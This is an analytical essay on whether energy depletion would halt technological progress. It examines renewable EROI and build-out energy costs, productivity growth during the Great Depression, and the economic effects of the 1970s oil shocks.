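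The published figures imply that people turn about 41% of delivered fossil energy into useful energy, and about 86% of delivered electricity. One unit of energy invested in fossil fuels yields 8.5 delivered units, or 3.5 useful ones. The invested unit could itself have provided 0.41 useful units, so the net gain is about 3.1. One unit invested in renewables with an EROI of 4.6 yields 4.6 × 0.86, or just under 4.0, useful units. Subtracting the 0.86 useful units that the invested unit could have provided as electricity leaves the same net gain of about 3.1. The median published EROI is 23.6 for wind and 11.4 for solar. Solar's median gives a net gain of 8.9, nearly three times that of fossil fuels.

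The historical figures also count against the pessimists. At the point of use, the EROI of fossil fuels fell from 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020. By the formula above, this lowered the net share of output by only 1.4 percentage points in half a century, from 89.6% to 88.2%. Over the same period, the useful-stage EROI rose from 2.9 to 3.5 because engines, boilers and power stations wasted less. It edged up even for oil products. Natural gas was the exception, falling from 14.3 to 9.5. Depletion does lower EROI, as the argument claims, but slowly enough that efficiency gains have more than made up for it.

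Past slow decline does not guarantee that future decline will be slow. Brockway and his colleagues warned that net energy from fossil fuels could fall quickly, because their EROI estimate of 6 is much closer than 30 to the level below which net energy drops steeply. This risk supports replacing fossil fuels early.

Replacement is harder for some uses than others. For road transport, renewable electricity breaks even at an EROI of only 2.4, because combustion engines waste so much energy. For low-temperature heating, mostly of buildings and water, the break-even EROI is 14.3, above the solar median, because gas boilers waste little. Heat pumps deliver several units of heat for each unit of electricity because they move heat from outdoors instead of making it. If they took over heating up to 100°C, the break-even EROI for the whole economy would drop from 4.6 to 2.2, although making the heat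 pumps would itself take energy.

The most common objection concerns storage. Solar and wind sometimes produce more power than people need, so grid operators must store or discard the surplus. Aramendia and colleagues used storage and waste figures from eight published plans for cleaner grids in the European Union, France, Britain and the United States. In the most demanding American plan, operators store about 25% of solar and wind output and discard 14%. Solar and wind still beat the average fossil mix on net energy in all eight plans. Wind mostly also beat coal and gas taken separately, but solar often did worse than they did. All the plans are for rich countries, so they offer little evidence of how a poor country with a weak grid would cope.

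The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The renewable estimates come from studies that add up the energy used in each known manufacturing step, which misses some suppliers. A fuller method can raise the estimated energy use by 13% to 33%, but even an increase of a third would lower the solar median only to about 8.6, still well above 4.6. The fossil figures leave out the energy used to build rigs, refineries and pipelines, which makes fossil fuels look better than they are.

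### Building the replacement in time

A high lifetime energy return helps little if the energy has to go in first. A solar farm needs nearly all of its energy input before it produces anything, whereas a gas power station uses most of its input as it runs. Published energy payback times, meaning how long a source takes to generate as much energy as it took to make, are 0.7 to 3.1 years for solar and 0.9 to 1.9 years for wind.

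When a fleet of solar panels grows quickly, making new panels takes energy equal to much of the fleet's output. If the fleet grows by a fraction g each year and the energy payback time is T years, the share of output needed is g × T. With a two-year payback and 25% growth, the share is half. With a three-year payback and 33% growth, it is nearly all, so the fleet provides almost no net energy until growth slows.

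The burden on the whole economy is smaller, because the rest of the energy system can supply some of the energy needed to build the panels. Suppose fossil fuels supply 80 of every 100 units of delivered energy. At the efficiencies above, about 38 units of electricity would do the same work. To replace everything in 25 years, companies would have to add about 1.5 units of yearly output each year. If panels take two years to generate the energy used to build them, this would take about 3 units of energy a year. Replacing everything in ten years would take more than 7. These rough figures leave out new power lines, batteries and vehicles, which might add a lot, and the energy saved as oil and gas companies wind down.

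A growing economy could absorb a loss of about 3%. A loss of 7% or more, in a decade when oil was already scarce, would feel like a long recession. Aramendia and colleagues accept that net useful energy could dip during the build-out, and their calculation covers only the period after it. The EROI studies do not refute the pessimists' warning about such a dip, and that risk is a reason to start the build-out early.

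The claim that there are too few metals is weaker. The version in circulation comes from Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland, who estimated in 2021 that replacing fossil fuels would take over 220,000 new power plants, nearly five times as many as existed in 2018. The number is so high mostly because solar farms are small. By his figures, it takes 213 average ones to match an average coal plant. His estimates of the metal required also assumed four weeks of backup power in batteries, which hardly any grid planner proposes. Wang, Hausfather and colleagues (2023) found in *Future demand for electricity generation materials under different climate mitigation scenarios* that known reserves are enough to build the generators, though they did not count batteries.

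Copper is the more realistic worry. In 2025 the IEA projected that existing and planned mines would fall about 30% short of the copper needed in 2035, and a new mine typically takes a decade or more to open. Ore grades are also falling. When the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which nearly doubles the energy used at that stage. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables, though the cables have to be thicker. Copper shortages raise prices and cause delays, but they seem unlikely to stop the build-out altogether.

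Recycling can't make metals last forever. If recyclers recover 70% of a metal each time and equipment lasts 30 years, one tonne provides as much use as 3.3 tonnes used once (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …), or about a century of use. Recovering 90% gives three centuries. This limit matters in the very long run but has little bearing on the next fifty years.

Replacing diesel looks less difficult now than it did ten years ago. Trucks carry almost everything, including the parts for solar farms, and Alice Friedemann's *When Trucks Stop Running* (2015) reported that nearly all the electric truck companies she had studied had failed. But the Associated Press reported in 2025 that battery trucks made up 22% of new heavy trucks sold in China in the first half of that year, up from about 9% a year earlier. Big mining trucks and long-distance freight in large, thinly populated countries will take longer to electrify.

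These users need not give up diesel at once. The world uses about 28 mb/d of diesel and similar fuels. Refineries might get 20 mb/d of them from the 51 mb/d of oil that existing and approved projects could still supply in 2050. Electric trucks, railways and other fuels would have a quarter of a century to close the remaining gap of about 8 mb/d, so depletion at that pace would be manageable.

Falling costs have weakened the pessimists' case more than any other development. The price of electricity from new solar farms has fallen by about 90% since 2010, and BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, less than a tenth of the 2010 level. The forum series' argument that recessions cap energy prices matters only if the substitutes cost more than the fuels they replace, and in many places new solar power is now cheaper. Up-front cost still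 matters, because a poor country that borrows at 12% may be unable to finance a solar farm that would be a bargain at 4%.

Prices also offer a rough check on EROI. Solar panels sold for around ten US cents a watt in 2025, and in a sunny place each watt generates about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a year. If suppliers had spent the whole price on electricity at six cents a kilowatt-hour, they could have bought less than 1.7 kilowatt-hours per watt, or about 13 months of the panel's output. This may underestimate the energy used, because it leaves out installation, coal heat is cheaper than electricity, and Chinese manufacturers were selling at a loss. But the price covers every supplier, including those that the manufacturing studies miss, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels generate barely more energy than it takes to make them.

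### *The Limits to Growth*

The most famous forecast of industrial decline, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), relies on a similar mechanism. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built its computer model, World3, which links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. As resources run down, industry has to devote more of its capital to obtaining them. In the model, the share is 5% while at least 60% of the original stock is left, 10% when half is left, and 50% when 30% is left. These figures form a cliff shaped much like the net-energy curve. Investment eventually becomes too low to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output falls.

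In *Update to limits to growth* (2020), Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with data up to about 2019. Two fitted best. One assumes twice the resources of the original standard run and ends in collapse. In the other, very rapid technical progress turns the collapse into a milder decline. The two scenarios had barely diverged by 2019, so it was not possible to tell from the data which was more accurate. The study therefore does not confirm that collapse is on schedule, although people often cite it as if it did. In the collapse scenario that fits, the main cause is pollution rather than a shortage of resources.

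*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data and found a decline driven by resources, with industrial output peaking in the mid-2020s. But World3 treats all non-renewable resources, fuels and metals alike, as one stock, which limits what any such recalibration can show. In the model, technology can make the stock last longer, but industry can't switch from coal to sunlight, which was the LessWrong commenters' objection.

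The physicist Tom Murphy thinks such details are beside the point. In Do the Math's *The Ball Comes to Rest*, he compares modern civilisation to a golf ball hit hard in a room full of glass. Nobody can predict the bounces, but the ball is certain to stop. He cites falling ore grades, depleted soils and groundwater, and above all the loss of wildlife, and he thinks it is up to optimists to show that an unsustainable way of life can last.

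The golf ball comparison fails for energy, because the ball is hit only once, while the Earth receives fresh sunlight every day. It fits soils and species better, since solar panels don't restore them. Even if Murphy is right that modernity will have mostly stopped within about a century, a great deal of invention could happen in that time, so his forecast doesn't rule out further technological progress.

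### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct test would be a yearly figure for the world's useful-stage EROI, including the energy used to make drilling rigs, power lines and batteries. The pessimists should expect it to fall steeply in the 2030s. Aramendia and colleagues calculated a series up to 2020 that leaves out the energy used to make equipment, and it rises slightly.

Data from China could show whether a fast build-out causes a dip in net energy, since China installs more solar and wind power than any other country. Statisticians would need to subtract the energy used by its mines, power companies, and panel and battery factories from its total supply. If the remainder fell for several years while the total rose, that would confirm a dip. For storage, researchers need a full energy account of a working grid that gets most of its power from the sun and wind, rather than estimates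 based on plans.

A simpler way to test how much renewables depend on fossil fuels is to see what happens to the prices of panels and batteries when oil, coal and gas stay expensive for years. Those prices should rise if making panels and batteries depends heavily on fossil fuels, so if they keep falling, the dependence is weak.

Evidence on whether a poorer society would stop inventing things has to come from what laboratories and engineers did while their economies shrank, because energy statistics can't settle the question.

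## The Great Depression: rapid technical progress in a collapsed economy

Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by more than a quarter, unemployment reached about 25%, and thousands of banks failed. This was the worst slump in the country's industrial history, though factories, universities and courts survived. If people stop inventing things when the economy shrinks, the effect should be visible in the 1930s.

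In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that Americans made more technological progress between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of their history. He means that businesses adopted better methods faster than in any other peacetime period of the twentieth century. He also thinks that inventors built up a stock of barely used ideas, which companies drew on in the 1950s and 1960s.

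### Measuring from peak to peak

Field measures progress by total factor productivity (TFP). Economists find its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

Here a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 23% in this period. If output grows by 3% while capital and labour each grow by 1%, TFP grows by 2%.

The 1930s are an unusually clear case because the inputs hardly changed. David Henderson, who reviewed Field's later book on the subject, reports on Econlib that employment and capital were about the same in 1941 as in 1929, yet real output was 33% to 40% higher, depending on how one adjusts for price changes. That is growth of 2.3% to 2.8% a year over twelve years, nearly all of it from TFP.

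The result depends heavily on which years one compares. Idle equipment lowers TFP in a slump, and recovery raises it again. Comparing 1929 with 1933 would therefore make it look as if Americans had lost technology, and comparing 1933 with 1941 would overstate their progress. Field compares years near the top of the business cycle, when most workers and machines were busy.

John Kendrick, who compiled the productivity tables that Field uses, found that TFP grew by 1.6% a year from 1929 to 1937, slower than the 2% of the 1920s. But unemployment was 14.3% in 1937, compared with 3.2% in 1929, and it was no better in 1940. Field chose to end his comparison in 1941, when unemployment averaged 9.9%, as the closest thing to a peacetime peak before the war.

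Rearmament had already begun by 1941, which is an obvious worry when comparing that year with 1929. Field answers that military spending was only about 5% of national output in 1941, and that by the end of the year the government had spent just 2.5% of its military spending for 1941 to 1945. Manufacturers had therefore had little time to learn from making weapons. The spending did put people back to work, but that makes 1941 more comparable to 1929.

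With 1941 as the end point, Kendrick's tables give these rates of TFP growth, in per cent a year:

| | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private economy outside farming | 2.02 | 2.31 | 1.29 |
| Telephones | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| Electric utilities | 2.51 | 5.55 | 5.87 |
| Railways | 1.63 | 2.91 | 2.56 |

Robert Solow's 1957 study of American growth shows the same pattern in more extreme form. His annual data imply technical progress of 0.78% a year for the 1920s, 2.36% for 1929–41 and 0.89% for 1941–48.

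### Laboratories, motors, roads and railways

Companies kept hiring researchers through the worst of the slump. They founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928, and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. According to Field (2026), in *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle*, the number of people employed in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. He notes that chemists and engineers generally kept their jobs, while construction workers did not. Many of the companies with the biggest laboratories, including DuPont, General Electric and AT&T, were profitable again well before the war.

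Factories also finished switching to electric motors, though most of this change had happened in the 1920s. In a nineteenth-century factory, one large engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Once each machine had its own small motor, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

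Henderson's review lists other, less conspicuous advances from Field's book. Power companies learned to run older, low-pressure boilers on the exhaust steam from new high-pressure ones, which raised capacity by 40% to 90% with almost no extra fuel or labour. Railways treated their wooden sleepers so that they lasted twenty years instead of eight. New car paints dried in a few hours, while the old ones had taken up to three weeks. Chemists at DuPont produced nylon, Teflon and the clear plastic Lucite.

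In the 1920s Americans bought cars faster than anyone paved streets for them, and governments largely closed the gap with public works in the 1930s. The stock of streets and highways grew by 4.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, rising from the equivalent of 6.5% of the value of all private buildings and equipment to 10.7%. Field argues that this spending made trucking, retailing and house-building more productive for decades afterwards, whatever it did for employment at the time. Economists usually judge it by how little it did to end the Depression.

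Railways are his main example of progress under pressure. They could not borrow, and their capital shrank after 1931, so managers looked for ways to get more out of the track and engines they had. He thinks the advances in other sectors, including chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery, were largely independent of the Depression, and that so many arrived together partly by luck. His account therefore gives no reason to expect a slump to speed up invention in general.

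### Whether the growth was really that fast

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) is the most thorough challenge. It rebuilt the figures for 38 industries and found that Kendrick had undercounted the inputs, mainly because he missed most of the improvement in workers' education. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 who were in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% by 1938. Kendrick allowed for people moving into better-paid occupations, but not for clerks or machinists who had more schooling than their predecessors, so any extra output from that schooling was counted as TFP.

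Output per hour grew by 2.48% a year between 1929 and 1941. On Kendrick's figures, total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 2.27 percentage points of this. Bakker and colleagues attribute 0.46 points to better-qualified workers and 0.15 to capital, which leaves 1.86 for TFP. On their estimates, TFP grew faster in 1948–60 (1.98% a year) and 1960–73 (2.21%), so the 1930s were no longer the period of fastest growth. TFP still grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s (1.63%) or any earlier period they examined.

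Field had meanwhile raised his own estimate. He argued in 2011 that 1941 was not quite a peak, since unemployment was still well above its 1948 level, and that idle plant was holding measured TFP down. To correct for this he estimated how TFP moves with unemployment:

change in log TFP = 0.0283 − 0.0092 × change in unemployment (in percentage points)

Each extra percentage point of unemployment is associated with TFP about 0.9% lower. Had unemployment in 1941 been 3.8% instead of 9.9%, TFP would have been 5.6% higher. Spread over twelve years, that adds 0.47 percentage points to annual TFP growth, raising his original estimate from 2.31% to 2.78%.

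Bakker and colleagues reject the correction. The 9.9% unemployment rate includes people on government work schemes. Without them the rate was about 6%, which would cut the adjustment to TFP from 5.6% to 2.1%. They doubt that even the smaller adjustment is justified, because manufacturing wages rose by 10.6% in 1941, and employers rarely raise pay that fast when there are plenty of spare workers. They also cite research which found that idle capacity explains most of the fall in manufacturing TFP between 1929 and 1933, but was no longer distorting TFP by the eve of the war. Their argument seems stronger.

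Robert Gordon, another historian of American growth, would instead lower the estimate. He suspects that firms that could not afford new machines kept old ones running for longer than is assumed in official statistics. If so, the country had more capital than those statistics show, and its TFP grew about 0.18 percentage points a year more slowly. Nobody has direct evidence on when firms scrapped their machines. Edward Denison, writing in the 1980s, made a much larger allowance for education and put TFP growth in 1929–41 at less than half its rate in 1948–73.

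Which decade ranks first therefore depends on a few tenths of a percentage point and on choices of method. The ranking hardly matters to the pessimists' argument, because even the 1.86% estimate means that by 1941 Americans were getting about 25% more from the same inputs than in 1929, after the kind of slump that pessimists say ends progress.

### Whether the 1930s lived off the 1920s

A more serious doubt is that TFP measures the use of better methods, whenever somebody invented them. If businesses in the 1930s were mostly applying ideas from the 1920s, their progress tells us little about whether invention continued, and a longer slump might have emptied the larder. The industry figures from Bakker and colleagues give this some support. They show TFP growth in per cent a year:

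| | 1919–29 | 1929–41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole private economy | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Manufacturing | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Chemicals | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Vehicles and other transport equipment | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Electrical machinery | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Farming | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Growth halved in manufacturing, where most of the laboratories were, and fell by more than two-thirds in chemicals, the source of Field's best examples. Wholesale and retail trade contributed the most, 0.49 of the 1.86 points, as stores grew larger and trucks delivered to them on the new roads, though neither trucks nor big stores were new inventions. Trucks carried 3.3% of freight between cities in 1929 and 9.7% in 1939.

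The three found that in the 1920s, the manufacturing industries that added the most electric motor power per hour of work also had the largest speed-up in TFP. They found no such relationship in the 1930s, so factories had probably already gained most of the benefit from electric motors.

Field accepts that the 1920s built up a stock of ideas for later use, but he thinks the 1930s replenished it. Two historical lists of important innovations, by Alfred Kleinknecht and Jacob Schmookler, both peak in the 1930s. The decade's best-known inventions reached the market too late to affect TFP by 1941. Nylon stockings went on sale across the country in 1940, and commercial television began in July 1941. If the slump had stopped invention, productivity should have faltered once companies had used up the older ideas, perhaps in the 1950s, but it grew faster than before.

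Military research complicates this last point, because it gave post-war industry radar, better welding and much else. Nobody can divide the growth of the 1950s neatly between the two sources. But research staffs more than quadrupled between 1927 and 1940, and they very likely discovered something useful. The harvest argument is mostly right about the TFP figures but much weaker as a claim about invention.

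### Patents and failed banks

Patent studies measure invention more directly. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) looks at companies with research laboratories, comparing those in counties with many bank failures with those elsewhere. Companies in the worst-hit counties produced fewer and less influential patents, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was modest because many leading research companies were in places where fewer banks failed or in industries that needed less capital.

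Most inventors did not work for such companies. In the 1920s about 70% of American patents went to independent inventors, who worked for themselves much as the founders of technology start-ups do now. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, followed them through a century of patent records. Within each state, they compared counties where more banks had suspended business with counties where fewer had, before and after the crisis.

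Independent patenting fell by 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap was still there seventy years later. The decline was greatest among young and inexperienced inventors. In the same counties, large companies took out more patents than before, and young, inexperienced inventors accounted for much of the increase. People who could no longer afford to invent alone probably went to work for large companies.

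Babina and colleagues' most useful result for judging future setbacks is that independent inventors seem to have suffered because they lost their backers, not because local output had fallen. Banks seldom lent to inventors directly, so a bank failure mattered mainly as a sign that local people with savings to invest had lost them. The researchers found much the same decline in patenting when they used other measures of lost local capital, but not when they used unemployment or the fall in retail sales.

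Comparing counties can't detect a decline that hit every county equally, but the national totals are consistent with the county results. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?*, patent filings by independent inventors plunged in the 1930s and never recovered, while filings by companies fell much less.

The country's loss is harder to measure, because no one can know what the inventors who gave up in 1931 would have made. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the research, found that the number of patents fell in distressed areas but the number of later citations to them did not. This suggests that most of the missing patents would have had little influence. But inventors in the last quarter of the century were still citing 36% of the patents that independents filed in 1928 and 1929, compared with 25% to 30% of those filed by companies with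 laboratories, so independents were not second-rate as a group.

These findings are compatible with Field's. Total patenting fell, but companies that could fund research from their own profits continued it. Inventors who depended on outside funding fared much worse.

### A slump in demand and a shortage of energy

Americans in the 1930s were poor despite having ample resources. Households and businesses had cut their spending, so mines, farms and factories could not sell all they could produce. Prospectors discovered the East Texas oil field in October 1930, for example, and by the following summer crude there was selling for as little as ten cents a barrel. The governor of Texas sent in troops to shut the wells. US crude production still rose from about 1.0 billion barrels in 1929 to 1.4 billion in 1941.

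In an energy descent, the shortage would be real, so nearly everything Field describes would take more from the rest of the economy. When a government hires unemployed men to build a road with cement that nobody is buying, the rest of the country gives up very little. If diesel is short, the road crew's fuel has to come from a farmer or a haulier. Spare resources allowed progress in the 1930s with little sacrifice elsewhere. An economy short of energy would have idle workers and machines but no spare fuel to put them to work.

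Much of the progress also came from new uses of oil and electricity. Bakker and colleagues calculate that industries connected with the internal combustion engine supplied 32% of TFP growth between 1929 and 1941, and electrical industries another 9%. The first figure includes all of wholesale and retail trade, which they admit is generous. Even so, bigger stores with fleets of trucks were an improvement because petrol was cheap. Farming, the second-largest contributor, gained from tractors and artificial fertiliser, which takes a lot of energy to make.

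Total American energy use was only about 6% higher in 1940 than in 1930, according to the US Energy Information Administration's historical estimates, while output was around 30% higher. Oil and gas had displaced some coal, and engineers had learned to waste less of all three. So rapid progress did not require rapid growth in energy use. But nobody was forcing Americans to use less, and they could choose the savings that were profitable. Sustaining progress while total energy use falls every year is much harder.

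The search for savings is the mechanism most likely to survive an energy decline. Railway managers who couldn't borrow found ways to do without new equipment, and managers who couldn't get fuel would have at least as strong a reason to do without it. They might look for improvements like the high-pressure boilers. Engineers would work on different problems, and they might make a good deal of progress that TFP would hardly measure, since its formula doesn't include energy as an input.

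Laboratories might survive too, but they would be harder to protect now than in the 1930s. Standard Oil of New Jersey paid $35 million for the oil patents of the German chemical cartel IG Farben. Bakker and colleagues estimate that this was about 30% of what all American industry spent on research in 1930, which puts the total at about $117 million, or roughly an eighth of 1% of GDP. A government or a few profitable companies could have kept funding research on that scale through almost any crisis. Research now takes a far larger share of output, and some of the equipment, such as a factory for advanced chips, costs billions of dollars and needs suppliers in many countries.

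The results on failed banks apply to a future crisis with fewer reservations, because a financial crisis cuts off inventors' money whatever its cause. If expensive energy set off a wave of defaults, companies with large profits would probably keep their researchers, while start-ups and lone inventors would lose their backers. Some of those start-ups might never come back, as the independent inventors of the 1930s did not. This suggests that a setback might concentrate AI research in fewer, richer companies before it stopped any of it.

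American institutions also mattered. Britain had a milder slump, but its TFP grew by only about 0.7% a year between 1924 and 1937. Bakker and colleagues blame tariffs and cartels, which protected inefficient British firms, while American firms faced more competition in a huge home market. The United States also took in many of the scientists who fled Germany. The depth of a slump is evidently a poor guide to how fast technology will advance during it. If an energy shortage led governments to close borders and protect old industries, those policies could do more damage than the loss of fuel.

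The Depression lasted about a decade, while pessimists expect energy to decline for several. A large stock of unused technical ideas would help for the first ten or fifteen years. Field's method compares one economic peak with the next, so it would not work in a permanent decline. Economists would have to track research staff, patents and the performance of machines instead.

The closest American example of a real shortage came just after the twelve years Field studied. In 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied 97% of the country's natural rubber, and German submarines shut down the fleet of 250 tankers that carried oil from the Gulf Coast to the East. Factories halted work because they lacked materials and parts, and managers hoarded whatever they could get, which made the shortages worse. Field reports that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945.

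He blames the switch to war production more than the shortages. Companies that had spent years learning to make cars and refrigerators had to make bombers, and most of what they learned from the bombers was useless after 1945. The record is slightly easier to interpret for industries that made no munitions, although they too lost skilled workers and investment to the war. Their output per hour rose every year from 1939 to 1941, fell in 1942 and 1943, and did not rise again until 1945. Meanwhile, the government paid for an entire synthetic rubber industry, using chemistry that companies had developed before the war. It could build the industry quickly because the country still had plenty of oil to make the rubber from.

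## The oil shocks of the 1970s: slower growth and redirected invention

The 1970s are a better test than the Depression of whether expensive energy holds back technology. Americans in the 1930s had more oil than they could sell, whereas in the 1970s oil became scarce and expensive twice within six years, in peacetime and while most Americans had jobs. Productivity growth slowed at about the same time and took two decades to recover.

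### Two shocks and three recessions

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Eleven days later the Arab members of OPEC announced an embargo against countries that supported Israel, and they cut production. By November they were pumping 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a loss of 7.5% of world output, according to Hamilton's *Historical Oil Shocks* (2010). Other producers replaced only a small part of the loss. The economist Lutz Kilian thinks the figure overstates the embargo's effect, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had been pumping unusually large amounts in September. On 1 January 1974 the Gulf states raised their price from $5.12 to $11.65 a barrel. The embargo ended that March, but the price stayed up.

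American price controls, which President Nixon had introduced in 1971, made the shortage worse. More than 1,000 filling stations had already closed for lack of petrol by June 1973, four months before the war. Because the law held down the price at the pump, drivers had to queue. Hamilton cites an estimate that queueing added 12% to the cost of petrol for city drivers in December 1973 and 50% in March 1974.

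The second shock began with strikes during the Iranian revolution. Between October 1978 and January 1979, Iran's output fell by 4.8 million barrels a day, about 7% of world production, and Saudi Arabia and others made up roughly a third of the loss. Iraq's attack on Iran in September 1980 removed another 6% of world production, which other producers replaced within months. The real price of oil doubled between 1978 and 1981.

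Oil stayed expensive long after the shortages ended. World consumption fell in the early 1980s as people learned to use less, and Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production to support the price. It abandoned that effort in 1986, when oil fell to $12 a barrel from $27 the year before. The Suez crisis of 1956 had removed a larger share of world output than the shortages of the 1970s, 10.1%, but production was back to normal by the following February.

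The United States had recessions from November 1973 to March 1975, from January to July 1980, and from July 1981 to November 1982. These recessions fit a wider pattern. Hamilton (2011) points out in *Oil shocks and economic recessions* that every American recession but one since the Second World War followed a rise in oil prices, and that every disruption of the oil market but one came before a recession.

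The first recession began within weeks of the embargo and before the largest price rise, which makes it hard to blame entirely on oil. Aceso Under Glass' *The oil crisis of 1973* (2020) argues from the order of events that the economy was already in trouble. The American stock market started to fall in January 1973, and food prices were rising very fast by August. Wholesale prices support this. Between August 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and August 1973, lumber rose by 42% and foodstuffs by 96%, but crude oil by only 10%. In 1981 the Federal Reserve was holding interest rates close to 20% to stop inflation, which would probably have caused a recession at any oil price. Oil very likely deepened all three slumps, but other causes contributed to each.

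### How much of the productivity slowdown was due to oil

Output per hour of work in the United States grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly in 1973–95 than in 1959–73, according to Monthly Labor Review's *The 1970s slowdown revisited* (2005). Over 22 years, a slowdown of that size leaves output per hour about a fifth lower than it would have been. Growth then sped up by about 1 percentage point a year in 1995–2001.

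In a 2004 paper, Yale economist William Nordhaus traced the productivity slowdown industry by industry, using figures from 1947 to 2001. NBER's *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005) summarises his results. Productivity growth fell most in pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction. Industries hit hard by the energy crises, including electric utilities, car manufacturing and air transport, accounted for about two-thirds of the slowdown. Nordhaus compared the energy shocks to an earthquake, with the worst-affected industries nearest the epicentre.

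Productivity could fall in some of these industries even as their engineers kept learning. A pipeline needs much the same crew whether it is full or half empty, so output per worker drops when less oil flows through it. High oil prices also make it profitable to drill poor wells, where each worker produces fewer barrels. Nordhaus's two-thirds is a high estimate of energy's share of the slowdown, because it includes the whole slowdown in each affected industry. Carmakers, for example, were also coping with new rules on safety and exhaust fumes.

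The dates don't fit an explanation based only on oil. Before the first shock, Nordhaus himself had reported in *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* (1972) that growth in output per hour fell from 3.11% a year in 1948–55 to 2.51% in 1955–65 and 1.88% in 1965–71. Oil became cheap again in 1986, but productivity growth stayed low for another nine years. Nordhaus also found that a slowdown in the early 1900s was larger than the one in the 1970s, though US oil production was worth only 0.4% of national output in 1900.

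Nordhaus attributes the long delay to aftershocks. For example, expensive energy may have made existing machines obsolete, leaving companies with less useful equipment than their accounts showed. If so, buyers should have offered less for used machines that burned a lot of fuel. *Energy Obsolescence and the Productivity Slowdown* tested this on four types of machine tools and five types of construction equipment. Prices did not generally fall after the shocks, and prices of used construction equipment, which needs more energy than machine tools, tended to rise.

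Evidence from other countries supports the energy explanation more strongly. The economist Michael Bruno compared ten industrial countries and attributed about 60% of the slowdown in their manufacturing to higher energy and raw material prices. He also blamed government policies that reduced demand in response to the shocks. Oil probably explains a large part of the slowdown in the 1970s, when prices were rising, but much less of the slow growth after 1986.

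### The cost-share argument and where it fails

Many economists doubted that oil could have done so much damage, because energy is a small part of total costs. A company buys energy until the last unit adds only as much revenue as it costs, so the units it would give up first are worth about what it pays for them. If an economy spends $5 of every $100 on energy and loses a tenth of its supply, it loses energy worth 50 cents, and output should fall by about 0.5%.

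The usual equation for this, the Cobb–Douglas production function, gives the same answer:

Y = A × K^a × L^b × E^s

Here Y is output, A is technology, and K, L and E are capital, labour and energy. The exponent s is energy's share of costs. If s is 0.05 and energy falls by 10%, output is multiplied by 0.9^0.05, or about 0.995.

The rule predicts almost no damage from the first oil shock, in 1973. Fossil fuels cost the United States no more than about 3% of its output before the shock, so losing 7.5% of its oil should have reduced output by about 0.2%. But output fell by about 3% between late 1973 and early 1975. Other causes of the recession explain some of the difference, but the rule also leaves out several ways a shortage does harm.

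It assumes everyone stays at work. Hamilton (2009), in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08*, found that oil shocks reduce consumer spending, especially on American-made cars. A family unsure about the price of petrol puts off buying a car, and the factory lays off workers. The country loses what those workers would have made, which can be worth far more than the missing fuel.

It also measures the value of energy by its price, which fails when governments hold the price down. A driver who queued for an hour in March 1974 valued the petrol at more than the pump price. With queues, fuel also went to people who had time to wait instead of those whose businesses depended on it.

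Finally, the rule works only for small cuts unless other inputs can easily replace energy. A haulage company that loses a tenth of its diesel can't make up for it by hiring another driver. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If energy becomes 1% more expensive compared with other inputs, companies use ε% less of it compared with them. In the Cobb–Douglas function ε is 1. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, used a more general function that allows other values. When capital, labour and technology stay the same and output starts at 1, their function reduces to:

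output = [(1 − s) + s × x^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

where x is the fraction of the original energy supply that remains. With a cost share of 5%, it gives these losses of output:

| Elasticity of substitution | 1% less energy | 10% less energy | 30% less energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.06% | 4.5% | 26% |

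The cost share gives a good estimate of the damage from a 1% cut, whatever the elasticity. For a 10% cut, the estimate is still roughly right at an elasticity of 0.1, but it is about nine times too low at 0.02.

Hassler and colleagues think the actual short-run value of ε is close to zero. In American data from 1949 onwards, the share of output spent on fossil fuels rose and fell almost exactly with their price, which is what happens when people keep using nearly the same amount. Their estimates of ε over a single year range from about 0.005 to 0.054.

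The bottom row of the table is still too pessimistic for the 1970s. It implies that a 10% cut would also raise energy's share of national income from 5% to about 90%, and nothing like this happened. Energy use fell, but so did employment and factory output, so the remaining workers and machines were not nearly so short of fuel. The row is more relevant to a sudden cut in an economy at full employment, before anyone has had time to adapt.

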